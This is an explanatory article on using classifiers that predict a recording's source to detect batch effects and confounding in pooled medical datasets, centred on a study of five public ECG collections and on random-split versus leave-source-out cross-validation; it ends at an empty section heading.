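# Source-identification classifiers as a test for batch effects in medical time-series data

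## Batch effects and how a source classifier detects them

A source classifier is a model trained to predict which hospital, cohort, dataset or device a medical recording came from. Researchers use it to test for batch effects, which are systematic differences between groups of recordings caused by how people collected or processed them rather than by the condition under study. The test matters most when a team pools recordings from several sources to train a diagnostic model. Some sources may contribute far more sick patients than others. If the recordings also differ detectably by source, the diagnostic model can score well by recognising the source, but it will not do as well at a hospital outside the pool.

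### The recordings and what differs between sources

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A standard ECG uses ten electrodes to produce twelve channels, called leads, and usually lasts about ten seconds. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's much weaker electrical activity from the scalp, using between a few and 256 electrodes, for minutes or days. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (functional MRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, by scanning the whole brain every second or every few seconds. Analysts usually average the signal within each brain region, so each region becomes one channel.

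The sampling rate, the number of measurements per second, limits the frequencies a recording can capture. A device that takes 500 samples a second captures nothing faster than 250 cycles a second (250 Hz). Most ECG and EEG systems also filter the signal. A high-pass filter removes slow drift from breathing or sweat, a low-pass filter removes fast muscle noise, and a notch filter removes the hum that mains electricity induces in the wires, at 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. The sampling rate and filters leave traces in the recording. For example, a leftover ripple at 60 Hz, or an unusually clean gap there, narrows down the country where the recording was made.

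The most obvious difference between sources is equipment. *Detect and Correct Bias in Multi-Site Neuroimaging Datasets* (Wachinger, Rieckmann and Pölsterl, 2020) lists field strength, manufacturer, pulse sequence and head position among the factors that change an MRI scan. It also cites a finding from ADNI, a multi-site Alzheimer's study with a carefully standardised protocol, that the measured volumes of one person's brain structures varied roughly ten times as much between scanners as between repeat scans on the same scanner.

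Processing can differ too, even between two hospitals with the same ECG machine. They may export at different sampling rates, round the voltages differently, or cut and pad recordings to different lengths. The patients also differ. A screening programme and an emergency department see people of different ages and in different states of health, and these differences show in the signal.

Differences in labelling are easier to overlook. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Curators labelled the Indiana University images by hand from the radiology reports. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) labels came from a rule-based text program. For Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the team trained its own text model on a few hundred hand-labelled reports.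 Because the methods differed, the label "pneumonia" may mean slightly different things across the three sources.

### Batch effects, signatures and confounding

*When no answer is better than a wrong answer* (Bridgeford, Powell and colleagues, 2025) quotes a consensus definition of batch effects as "systematic technical differences when samples are processed and measured in different batches", unrelated to biology. Differences in equipment and processing fit that definition, but differences in patients' ages do not. A source signature is broader and includes any features of a recording that let a source classifier recognise its origin, even those that reflect who the patients are. A successful classifier therefore shows that a signature exists, but more work is needed to show that the signature is a batch effect.

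Confounding is a misleading link between two things that arises because both vary with a third. Wachinger and colleagues illustrate it with grey hair, which is associated with Alzheimer's disease only because age makes both more likely. In pooled medical data, the source can be the confounder. When the signal and the diagnosis both vary with the source, some feature of the signal is associated with the diagnosis even though it has nothing to do with the disease.

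### Two links that must both exist

A source can mislead a diagnostic model only if it leaves a readable trace in the signal and also goes with the diagnosis. The second condition is a matter of prevalence, the share of recordings in a source that carry the diagnosis. If every source has the same prevalence, knowing the source is no help in guessing who is ill. If prevalences differ but nothing in the signal betrays the source, a model has nothing to read it from. (Batch effects can still do harm in the equal-prevalence case, by adding noise, but they do not offer a shortcut.)

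Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, turned these two conditions into separate measurements. "Detectability" is how well one can infer an attribute from the data, and "utility" is how strongly the attribute goes with the diagnostic label. They audited 25,331 photographs of skin lesions labelled malignant or benign, and the attributes came apart in an instructive way:

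| Attribute | Detectability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Original image height | 0.887 | 0.050 |
| Year of collection | 0.862 | 0.052 |
| Skin colour | 0.424 | 0.000 |
| Patient's age | 0.112 | 0.035 |

Skin colour could be predicted fairly well from the picture but was unrelated to the label, so it offered no shortcut in this dataset. Age was associated with the label but was hard to predict from the picture. Image height and year were both predictable from the picture and associated with the label, probably because they are proxies for the camera or the clinic. The original height could still be predicted after the team had resized and cropped every picture to the same dimensions, so resampling does not always remove a source signature.

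To translate the small utility scores into an effect on model performance, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial, fully readable attribute of similar utility and estimated a worst-case drop of about 0.2 in AUROC. The AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1, so a drop of 0.2 would turn a good model into a mediocre one.

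In the chest X-rays, both links were very strong. A neural network correctly identified the hospital system for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. Pneumonia prevalence was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH. Zech and colleagues then ranked patients only by their hospital's average pneumonia rate, which gave an AUROC of 0.861. A prediction made from the source alone is called a source-only baseline. It measures how much of a model's score the source could explain, which depends on the gap in prevalence between sources and on how many recordings each source contributes.

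Their actual pneumonia network, which they trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together, scored 0.931 on pooled test images. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone, 0.733 on NIH patients alone, and 0.815 on the Indiana images, which were not used in training. Much of the 0.931 must therefore come from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients.

That comparison could not separate the effect of prevalence from that of other differences between the hospitals, so the team also built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When prevalence was equal, the network performed about as well at Indiana as on the pooled test data. When prevalence differed roughly tenfold, the pooled score rose but the score at Indiana did not.

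Whether a team notices that its model relies on a batch effect depends on how it splits the data. Random-split cross-validation (also called K-fold) repeatedly tests the model on random parts of the pooled data. Every source appears in both the training and test sets, so a shortcut that works in training also works in testing. Leave-source-out cross-validation excludes one whole source from training each time and tests the model on that source. If the score is much lower than under the random split, the model may be relying on a shortcut, or the held-out patients may be harder to diagnose.

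### Building a source classifier

A source classifier tests the link between source and signal directly, without reference to any diagnosis. The recipe is short.

1. Pool the recordings from all sources, in the form in which the diagnostic model would receive them.
2. Replace each recording's diagnosis label with the name of its source.
3. Split the pool at random into a training part and a test part, with all recordings of any one patient on the same side.
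4. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the source.
5. Measure its accuracy on the test part, and compare that with chance and with the accuracy of always guessing the largest source.

The last step compares accuracy with both random guessing and always choosing the largest source, because sources are rarely equal in size. Suppose three hospitals contribute 800, 150 and 50 recordings. Guessing at random among the three would be right 33% of the time, but always choosing the first hospital would be right 80% of the time, so a classifier with 82% accuracy has learned very little.

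Keeping all of a patient's data in either the training set or the test set matters for a similar reason. If ten-second segments of one person's EEG appear in both, the classifier can identify the hospital by recognising the person, without learning how recordings differ between hospitals.

Almost any kind of classifier works, from a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) trained on a few summary measurements to a deep network trained on the raw signal. The classifier can also use another model's embeddings as input. An embedding is the list of numbers that a trained network uses to represent a recording, and a probe is a simple classifier trained on fixed embeddings to find out what information they contain. If a probe can predict the source, the embeddings still contain the source's signature.

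Some teams build a source classifier into the training of the diagnostic model. This method, called domain-adversarial training, rewards the network for correct diagnoses and penalises it for features that reveal the source.

### The classifier two-sample test

Statisticians call this procedure a classifier two-sample test. A two-sample test asks whether two sets of examples come from the same probability distribution. Classical versions, such as the t-test, work on one number at a time, so they are little use for a twelve-channel recording with thousands of samples per channel. The alternative is to train a classifier to tell the two sets apart and use its accuracy on held-out examples as the test statistic. The statistician Jerome Friedman proposed this idea in 2003, and Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) worked out its properties in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*.

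If two sources are of equal size and their recordings do not differ, nothing distinguishes the sources, and a classifier labels each test recording correctly with probability 1/2. The number of correct labels among n independent test recordings then follows a binomial distribution, so the accuracy has mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). For large n, the accuracy is approximately normally distributed.

Say the test part holds n = 400 recordings and the classifier gets 224 right, an accuracy of 0.56. Under "no difference" the standard deviation is √(1/1600) = 0.025, so

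z = (0.56 − 0.50) / 0.025 = 2.4.

An accuracy of 0.56 or higher would occur by chance a little under 1% of the time. It is therefore fairly strong evidence that the two sources differ, though it would be far too low for a diagnostic test.

The z-score measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the difference. With 40,000 test recordings, an accuracy of 0.51 gives z = 4, even though the classifier is barely better than chance. The accuracy itself reflects the size of the difference. In the balanced case, twice the accuracy of the best possible classifier equals one plus the total variation distance between the two sources (*General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, 2024).

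That distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If 0.56 were the highest accuracy any classifier could reach, the distance would be 0.12. The near-perfect accuracy of the hospital classifier for chest X-rays implies a distance close to 1.

The formula assumes independent recordings and sources of equal size, conditions that medical data often violate. Treating four hundred EEG windows from twenty patients as independent recordings makes the standard deviation too small and the evidence look too strong. When the sources differ in size, 1/2 is no longer the right chance accuracy. One remedy is to draw equal numbers of samples from each source. Another is to shuffle the source labels many times, retraining the classifier each time, to measure the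 accuracies that arise by chance.

### Why a score at chance does not prove that the sources match

Suppose the same classifier had scored 0.51 on the 400 recordings. That gives z = 0.4, which is unremarkable, but this result would not show that the data have no batch effect.

One reason is statistical power, the probability that a test picks up a difference that really exists. If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, Lopez-Paz and Oquab put the power at approximately

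Φ[ (ε√n − ½·z*) / √(¼ − ε²) ],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z* is the cutoff for significance, 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. A classifier with a true accuracy of 0.56 and 400 test recordings has a power of about 78%. With 100 recordings this falls to about 33%. If the true accuracy is only 0.52, then 400 recordings give a power of 20%, and it takes roughly 3,900 to reach 80%. Plenty of clinical datasets are smaller than that.

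The other reason is that ε depends on the classifier as well as on the sources. For the best possible classifier, which nobody has, ε is 1/2 only when the two distributions are identical. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) proves that, in large samples, its version of the test keeps its false-alarm rate even if the classifier is poor, and that a better classifier only adds power. A poor classifier therefore seldom raises a false alarm, but it can miss many real differences between the sources.

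Which batch effects a source classifier misses depends on the features of the data it uses. In one experiment, Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared a normal distribution with a heavier-tailed one that had the same mean and variance. The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which compares average ranks, did worst because the average ranks coincide. A network with a single layer of twenty hidden units did nearly as well as the best method. Similarly, a source classifier that receives only heart rate would miss a difference in notch filters.

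A flexible classifier finds subtler differences but needs more training data, and recordings used for training can't be used for the test. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) gives this as a reason not to use the method on small datasets. It adds that accuracy is a coarse statistic that reduces the test's statistical power, because it only counts right and wrong answers. *Conformal C2ST* (2025) tries to recover some of that power by comparing the ranks of the classifier's scores instead.

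A null result applies only to the version of the signal the classifier was given. Downsampling ECGs to 100 Hz before the check, for example, removes everything above 50 Hz, and a diagnostic model that later receives the full recordings may still detect a source signature in those frequencies.

### From gene chips to brain scans

The term "batch effect" comes from molecular biology. Laboratories process samples in batches, and differences in the day, technician or reagent lot can shift thousands of measurements at once. *Revisiting batch effect correction* notes that even identical blood samples can give substantially different data in separate runs, and says that the problem of correcting for these differences is still ill-defined.

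In the early 2000s, a blood test for ovarian cancer based on protein patterns looked very promising until critics showed that disease status in the underlying data was confounded with the day the laboratory ran the samples. The US Food and Drug Administration blocked the test's use pending further validation.

Computer vision researchers developed source classifiers separately. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) introduced a game called "Name That Dataset", in which players guess which of twelve well-known research collections a photograph belongs to. They trained a simple linear classifier on 1,000 images from each collection. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for chance, and its accuracy showed no sign of levelling off as they added training data.

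Torralba and Efros repeated the test using only cropped pictures of cars from five collections, to check whether the classifier was relying solely on differences in subject matter, such as city streets in one collection and single objects in another. It still reached 61% accuracy, compared with 20% by chance. They attributed the differences between collections to selection (which pictures people chose), capture (how photographers framed them) and labelling, which are similar to the causes of batch effects in medical recordings.

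Larger and more varied collections did not make it harder to identify which collection an image came from. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a classifier on images from three very large web collections and got 84.7% accuracy, against 33.3% for chance. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%, and a probe on the embeddings of a network trained without the collection names reached 78%.

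They also ran a control that medical studies could copy. They drew several fake "datasets" at random from a single collection and trained a network to tell them apart. The network could do this only by memorising individual images, which became harder as the number of images grew. With real collections, by contrast, more training data raised the accuracy on new images.

*Detect, Quantify, and Incorporate Dataset Bias* (Wachinger, Gutierrez Becker and Rieckmann, 2018) brought source classification to medicine, using brain scans from 15 public datasets covering 12,207 people. These were structural MRI scans, which are still images rather than time series. A random forest received only the volumes and thicknesses of brain structures, which standard software had extracted from the scans. The study used mainly healthy volunteers so that disease would not reveal the dataset. The classifier identified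 the correct dataset 73.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% by chance.

Chance is a weak comparison here because the datasets cover different populations, including children in some and elderly people in others. The 2018 study therefore trained a second classifier on age and sex alone, and it reached 42.2%.

The 2020 study by Wachinger and colleagues repeated the exercise with 17 datasets and reported 71.5% accuracy from brain measurements and 37.9% from age and sex. Chance was 5.9%, or 7.8% after allowing for unequal dataset sizes. Based on the listed sizes, always naming the largest dataset would have scored between 11% and 14%, so this stricter comparison changes little. The classifier almost never misclassified scans from single-site datasets with strict protocols. It confused datasets with similar populations more often, but still separated two autism collections with similar age ranges.

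Source classifiers also detect batch effects in tissue slides. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) predicted which site had submitted a tumour slide with an average AUROC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. Predictions from clinical characteristics averaged 0.623. Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, found site signatures in the embeddings of every large pretrained pathology model they tested. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) reports that diagnostic performance falls steadily as the correlation between centre and label grows.

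The age-and-sex baseline rules out only the two most obvious differences between people. Education, illness or medication could still account for part of the gap between 37.9% and 71.5%. Bridgeford and colleagues argue that claiming a batch effect means claiming that the batch itself changed the measurement, and that an association between batch and measurement cannot establish this. A source classifier measures association, so by their argument it cannot establish a batch effect on its own.

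Adjusting for age helps only where the sources' age ranges overlap. If one source scanned adolescents and adults and another scanned adults and the elderly, Bridgeford and colleagues would compare only the adults, since any correction outside that range relies on extrapolation. When they applied this rule to 27 brain-imaging datasets with more than 1,700 participants, their method was sometimes inconclusive where standard methods indicated with confidence that a batch effect was present or absent. Measuring the same people on every device avoids most of this problem, but public collections of recordings seldom include such data.

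## Telling five public ECG collections apart

In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) proposed source classification as a routine check for ECG data. They mainly asked whether cross-validation can predict how well a diagnostic model will perform at a hospital that supplied none of its training data. Random and leave-source-out splits should give different results only if the sources differ systematically, so the team also trained a network to predict each recording's source.

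### The recordings and their labels

The pool holds 103,438 twelve-lead ECGs. Most come from the training data of the 2021 PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge, a public contest in automated ECG diagnosis. The rest come from a database that Shandong Provincial Hospital in China released in 2022. The team merged the Challenge databases that share an origin, which left five sources.

| Source | Where the ECGs come from | ECGs used | Length (seconds) | Mean age |
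|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman–Ningbo | Two hospitals in China | 43,814 | 10 | 58.2 |
| CPSC | Eleven unnamed hospitals in China | 6,110 | 6–144 | 62.7 |
| Georgia | Emory University Hospital, USA | 8,892 | 5–10 | 60.8 |
| PTB | Germany and other European countries | 21,348 | 10–120 | 59.6 |
| Shandong | One hospital in China | 23,274 | 10–60 | 49.7 |

A source here is a collection, which may span several hospitals, so a classifier that recognises CPSC could be relying on practices at its eleven hospitals or on something the organisers did to all the files before release. The team left out a sixth database, from St Petersburg, because its 74 half-hour recordings were so unlike those in the other five.

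The four Challenge sources use SNOMED CT, a general medical vocabulary, while Shandong uses codes from the American Heart Association. With the help of two cardiologists, the team translated the Shandong codes into SNOMED CT. They kept 17 labels. Each had to be one of the 30 diagnoses scored in the Challenge and occur at least 50 times in at least four sources. The translation lost some detail. For example, Shandong distinguishes atrial fibrillation with a rapid ventricular response from atrial fibrillation with a slow one, but the team merged both into plain atrial fibrillation.

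Sinus rhythm, the heart's normal rhythm, was harder to translate because the Shandong codes have no separate label for it. A normal ECG is in sinus rhythm by definition, but an abnormal one may not be. The team trained a logistic regression on the Challenge data to predict sinus rhythm from the other 16 labels, and used it to fill in the label for the abnormal Shandong ECGs. About 3,000 of Shandong's 16,858 sinus rhythm labels are therefore the model's predictions.

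Even after this work, most labels are far more common in some sources than in others. For six of the 17 labels, the table shows the percentage of each source's recordings that have the label.

| Label | Chapman–Ningbo | CPSC | Georgia | PTB | Shandong | Source-only AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinus rhythm | 18.5 | 15.1 | 19.7 | 85.1 | 72.4 | 0.81 |
| Sinus bradycardia (slow rhythm) | 37.8 | 0.7 | 18.9 | 3.0 | 11.6 | 0.75 |
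| Atrial flutter | 18.4 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.79 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 4.1 | 22.5 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 2.9 | 0.66 |
| Right bundle branch block | 1.5 | 30.4 | 6.1 | 0 | 3.1 | 0.83 |
| First-degree atrioventricular block | 2.7 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

The last column shows how well the source alone predicts each diagnosis. This baseline is derived from the published counts; Leinonen and colleagues did not calculate it. For right bundle branch block, a delay in the electrical signal to the right side of the heart, the source alone gives an AUROC of 0.83. A diagnostic model trained on the pooled data could therefore improve its predictions a good deal by recognising the source.

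Some of these gaps probably reflect coding more than illness. PTB has no recorded cases of right bundle branch block but 1,118 of the incomplete form, so it may file the complete form under another code. Altman (2026) describes a similar anomaly in Chapman–Ningbo in *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance*, which uses two of the same collections. Atrial flutter is more than four times as common there as atrial fibrillation, which Altman calls "a ratio no clinical population would produce".

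### The source classifier and its three inputs

The team reused one of their diagnostic models as the source classifier, a residual network based on the runner-up in the 2020 Challenge. A residual network is a deep convolutional network in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, which makes the network easier to train. This one has eight blocks. Age and sex bypass the blocks and enter through a separate layer near the output.

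The team prepared every ECG as they had for diagnosis, resampling it to 250 Hz and fitting it to 4,096 samples, or about 16.4 seconds. They cropped longer recordings at random and padded shorter ones with zeros, divided at random between the two ends. They then scaled the amplitudes to between 0 and 1. The network changed only at its output, which now assigned each ECG to one of five sources instead of scoring 17 labels that can occur together.

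The team put 70% of the recordings in the training set and 30% (about 31,000) in the test set, keeping the proportions of the sources the same in both. They then compared three sets of inputs:

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ECG, age and sex | 0.969 |
| ECG, age, sex and diagnoses | 0.973 |
| Diagnoses only | 0.625 |
| None (always guess Chapman–Ningbo) | 0.424 |

The diagnoses alone raise accuracy by 20 percentage points over guessing the largest source, which confirms that the sources differ in which conditions their patients have, or at least in how they label them. The ECG, age and sex together raise it by more than 54 points. The 17 diagnosis labels therefore capture only part of what distinguishes the sources.

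With the diagnoses added to the ECG, the network matched only about 120 more test recordings to the correct collection. It may still have used disease to tell the collections apart. An ECG network can detect a slow rhythm or atrial fibrillation from the trace, so the diagnoses may add little because the ECG already contains most of the same information.

Most of the confusion between sources involved Chapman–Ningbo. The network misclassified Chapman–Ningbo recordings more often than those of other sources, and often assigned other sources' recordings to it. The pattern was strongest when the network was given only diagnoses. It then assigned more Georgia recordings to Chapman–Ningbo than to Georgia. It also often assigned PTB recordings to Shandong.

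Leinonen and colleagues do not explain these errors, but the label counts may explain them. The pool contains 16,559 recordings with sinus bradycardia from Chapman–Ningbo and 1,677 from Georgia. Given only that label, Chapman–Ningbo is the better guess, at odds of about ten to one. Most recordings in both PTB and Shandong have the sinus rhythm label, so a recording with only that label is hard to assign to one or the other.

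The overall accuracy can also hide a poor result on a small source. CPSC makes up 5.9% of the pool, so a classifier that got every CPSC recording wrong and all the others right would still score 0.941. The average of the five per-source accuracies would have been more informative.

### What could distinguish the sources

The classifier's accuracy of 0.969 shows that the five collections have strong source signatures, but it doesn't show how much of each signature is a batch effect. Leinonen and colleagues acknowledge that the collections differ in patients and labels as well as equipment, but they did not measure how much each difference contributes to the signatures.

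The team didn't test a classifier on the ECG alone, or on age and sex alone, which Wachinger and colleagues used as a baseline for brain scans. Shandong's patients are on average eight to thirteen years younger than those in the other four sources, so age probably helps to identify Shandong. The other four have mean ages within five years of each other and standard deviations of 15 years or more, so age is little help in telling them apart. Sex is even less help, because the share of men is between 52% and 57% in every source.

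The network could also have told the collections apart by recording length, which remains visible after the data are prepared. At 250 Hz, a ten-second ECG fills 2,500 of the 4,096 positions and a six-second one fills 1,500, with zeros in the rest. Placing the padding at random hides where the recording starts but not how long it lasts. A network could therefore learn that an unpadded recording never comes from Chapman–Ningbo or Georgia, whose ECGs last ten seconds at most. Recording length is not a physiological difference, and the study did not check whether the network relied on it. Cutting every recording to five seconds before training would have tested this.

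Length cannot be the whole explanation, since other researchers have found source signatures in recordings of equal length. Altman pooled ten-second ECGs from Chapman–Ningbo and PTB-XL, the larger of the two databases in the PTB source. A classifier trained to tell the two apart reached an AUROC of 0.949 on the unfiltered signal. Chapman–Ningbo has about 2.6 times as much mains hum as PTB-XL, which is an obvious clue. But the AUROC was still about 0.90 after a 0.5–40 Hz band-pass filter, which considerably weakens the 50 Hz hum.

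Altman also added a control that the five-source study lacks. The project aimed to detect Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, in which an extra electrical pathway makes part of the heart contract early. The source classifier was given only recordings without the syndrome, so it could not use the syndrome to identify the source. This control is narrow, because only 142 of the 66,951 recordings have the diagnosis and removing them leaves every other difference between the sources in place. For example, sinus bradycardia appears in 36.7% of the remaining Chapman–Ningbo recordings and 2.9% of those from PTB-XL.

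Plagwitz, Vogelsang and colleagues (2023), in *The Necessity of Multiple Data Sources for ECG-Based Machine Learning Models*, came closer to ruling out differences between patients. They compared PTB-XL, the Chapman collection and the Georgia collection, using only ten-second recordings at 500 Hz. They took 150 ECGs with atrial fibrillation and 150 with sinus rhythm from each collection, and matched the patients for age and sex. They divided each ECG by its largest absolute value to remove differences in scale.

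They then described each recording by the short waveform patterns it contains and used an algorithm called UMAP to place similar recordings close together on a two-dimensional map. The algorithm received neither the diagnosis nor the source. Some regions of the map still corresponded to the diagnosis, but others to the source. The team had equalised prevalence, age, sex, length, sampling rate and scale as far as possible, so these cannot explain the grouping by source.

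The remaining differences include the equipment. PTB-XL was recorded on Schiller machines and the Chapman collection on General Electric machines, while little is known about how the Georgia ECGs were recorded. Plagwitz and colleagues caution that the collections could also still differ in annotation and in cohort characteristics other than age and sex. Their evidence is a picture of 900 recordings, with no accuracy reported, so it supports the idea that each collection has a signature beyond the obvious patient differences but gives little indication of how strong that signature is.

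The same team trained two convolutional networks on one collection at a time and tested them on the others. Balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, fell by 0.04 for both atrial fibrillation and first-degree atrioventricular block, and by 0.08 for predicting the patient's sex. Hospitals may disagree about what counts as a heart block, but they presumably record sex in much the same way, so the drop for sex probably comes from differences in the signals or the patients rather than from inconsistent labelling.

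Repeat recordings of the same patient could also have inflated the 0.969 result, because the network could recognise the person instead of the source. Leinonen and colleagues could not check for this in four of the five sources, because the Challenge data came without patient identifiers. In the Shandong data, which includes identifiers, they found 132 exact duplicates, about 0.13% of the pool.

The effect is probably small where anyone can estimate it. Of Shandong's 22,334 patients, 21,540 have a single recording. Altman reports that PTB-XL's own release identifies patients and 2,930 of its 21,799 recordings are repeat visits. Most test recordings in these two sources therefore come from people the network has never seen. No release of Chapman–Ningbo identifies patients. Its Chapman part has one recording per person by design, but its Ningbo part could contain repeat recordings.

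### Random-split and leave-source-out cross-validation

The source classifier shows that the collections can be told apart. The study's main experiments measure how much a change of source affects diagnosis, and how well each kind of cross-validation predicts that effect.

Both kinds of cross-validation divide the pooled data into K parts, or folds, test a model on each fold after training it on the others, and average the K scores. In the leave-source-out version, each fold is one whole source.

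Geras and Sutton (2013), in *Multiple-source cross-validation*, worked out what each procedure estimates. They suppose that every source has its own way of generating data, described by parameters β, and that nature draws each source's β independently from one common distribution. The quantity of interest is the out-of-source error, the expected error on data from a source with a newly drawn β. With K sources S₁, …, S_K making up the dataset D, the leave-source-out estimate is

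(1/K) · Σₖ error(train on D without Sₖ, test on Sₖ).

Each term in the sum is the error on a source left out of training, so the expected value of the estimate is the out-of-source error of a model trained on K − 1 sources. This estimate is slightly pessimistic, because the final model trains on all K sources and should do a little better. For random splits, the expected value is the error on new recordings from the same K sources, so adding more recordings does not bring the estimate closer to the out-of-source error.

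Repeating the random split many times does not help either. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) warn in their tutorial *Model validation in machine learning* that repetition only reduces the variation in an estimate of the wrong quantity. They argue that whatever will be new when the model goes into use must also be new in the test set.

The theory depends on the sources being a random sample of the places where the model might be used. The five ECG collections hardly meet this condition, since three are Chinese and supply about 71% of the recordings. Leinonen and colleagues list this among the study's main limitations. A leave-source-out score from this pool is better evidence of how a model would perform at another Chinese hospital than at a hospital in Nigeria, for example.

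To test the two procedures, the team held out each of the five sources in turn as the new hospital. They used both kinds of cross-validation, with four folds each, to estimate performance from the other four sources. Then they trained a final model on all four and measured its true performance on the held-out source. The error of an estimate is the cross-validated AUROC minus the true AUROC, so a positive error means the estimate was too optimistic.

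Besides the residual network, the study used a transformer (a network that weighs the relations between all parts of its input), logistic regression, and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Logistic regression and XGBoost received only age, sex and 20 measurements from one lead, not the waveform. The table shows the mean error in macro-AUROC, the unweighted average of the AUROCs for each label, with the standard deviation across the five sources in brackets.

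| Model | Random-split | Leave-source-out |
|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 0.112 (0.113) | −0.006 (0.137) |
| Transformer | 0.040 (0.026) | −0.030 (0.034) |
| Logistic regression | 0.047 (0.041) | 0.001 (0.045) |
| XGBoost | 0.068 (0.033) | 0.004 (0.026) |

Random splits overestimated performance for all four models. Leave-source-out estimates were close to correct on average for three of them and 0.030 too low for the transformer, an error in the direction that Geras and Sutton predict. That error is only slightly smaller than the transformer's 0.040 overestimate from random splits, but underestimating performance is the safer mistake in medicine.

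The leave-source-out errors also vary more from one test source to another, except with XGBoost. Random-split estimates are nearly the same whichever source is left out, because every fold contains a mix of all the sources in the training pool. A leave-source-out estimate averages only four scores, each from a different collection, so one unusual collection can change it substantially.

For a team with one new hospital in mind, the typical size of the error matters more than its average over many hospitals. Leave-source-out cross-validation lowers the root mean square error, which combines the mean error with the spread, for every model. The drop is largest for XGBoost, from 0.076 to 0.026. It is modest for the two neural networks, from 0.159 to 0.137 for the residual network and from 0.048 to 0.045 for the transformer.

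Five test sources are also too few to estimate the averages precisely. Dividing the standard deviation by √5 gives a standard error of about 0.05 for the residual network's 0.112 and about 0.06 for its −0.006. These standard errors are rough because the five experiments share most of their training data. The residual network's leave-source-out bias could easily be several hundredths in either direction. The agreement among four different models is better evidence of optimism than the size of any one figure. Geras and Sutton prove that no unbiased estimator of the variance of a leave-source-out estimate exists, so there is no standard remedy for this uncertainty. *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures* (2016) offers an unbiased estimator of the error itself and discusses its variance.

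Random splits look worse under micro-AUROC, which ranks all combinations of recording and label in a single list. Their mean errors range from 0.062 for the transformer to 0.180 for logistic regression, while the leave-source-out errors stay within about 0.02 of zero. This is probably because a model can raise its micro-AUROC by scoring common labels higher. That no longer helps at a hospital where other labels are common, and the prevalence table shows how much label frequencies can differ between two collections.

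### Does source recognition explain the optimism?

The study found, in the same data, that sources were recognisable, prevalence differed between them, and random splits gave over-optimistic results. Leinonen and colleagues suggest that models may learn noise specific to a source, but no experiment in the study isolates that mechanism, so the findings do not establish that the diagnostic models used the source as a shortcut.

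The team also trained each model on a single source, estimated its performance by random-split cross-validation within that source, and tested it on each of the other four, which allows a rough check. A model can't learn to use the source as a shortcut when all its training data come from one source, though it might still learn to separate hospitals within that source. If shortcuts were the main cause of the optimism, random-split estimates should be much less optimistic for these models than for models trained on pooled data.

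With single-source training, the residual network's mean error in macro-AUROC is about 0.048 across the five sources, compared with 0.112 on the pooled data. But logistic regression has nearly the same error in both settings (0.045 and 0.047), and so does XGBoost (0.068 in both). The transformer's error is larger with single sources, at 0.060 against 0.040. The comparison is imperfect because training on four sources should also make a model more robust and so reduce the error. Still, a good part of the optimism appears when models have no opportunity to recognise the source, so it must come from ordinary differences in patients, labels and signals.

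The residual network may be the exception because it receives the full waveform and is good at finding source signatures in it, although the transformer also receives the waveform and does not show the same pattern. One or two unusual test sources may also account for much of the difference, since the standard deviation of the residual network's pooled errors is as large as their mean.

Testing a model on a different source does not always lower its score. Models trained on any of the Challenge sources did best on Shandong, and some scored higher there than in their own cross-validation. The Shandong ECGs may be easier to classify because nearly 60% are normal and most carry a single label.

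An experiment like the one Zech and colleagues ran on chest X-rays would distinguish between these explanations. It would use some training sets in which a label is equally common in every collection and others in which it is not. The five collections are large enough to do this for the more common labels.

### When each kind of split is suitable

Leinonen and colleagues accept random splits when several hospitals develop a model together and will use it only in those hospitals. Future patients then come from the same sources as the pooled data, so random-split cross-validation estimates how well the model will perform on them. Even a model that relies on source signatures may keep its score there, at least until a hospital replaces its machines or its mix of patients changes.

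They recommend leave-source-out cross-validation for estimating performance at a hospital that has contributed no data. They warn that the estimate can be too pessimistic with only two or three sources, since removing one takes away much of the variety in the training data, but in clinical prediction they would rather underestimate performance than overestimate it. Baygin and colleagues add that the estimate is very uncertain when there are few centres. The method can also help to choose between models or settings. A team that uses it this way needs a second, nested round of leave-source-out splits to keep that choice from biasing the final estimate, and this multiplies the amount of computation.

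Leinonen and colleagues advise checking for batch effects with a source classifier "as a standard practice", whichever split a team uses. The check needs no new data and hardly any new code. Their results suggest running it on several inputs, as they did, and also on the ECG alone and on age and sex alone, which they did not test.

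## Danish and UK cohorts: when a recognisable source biases a diagnosis

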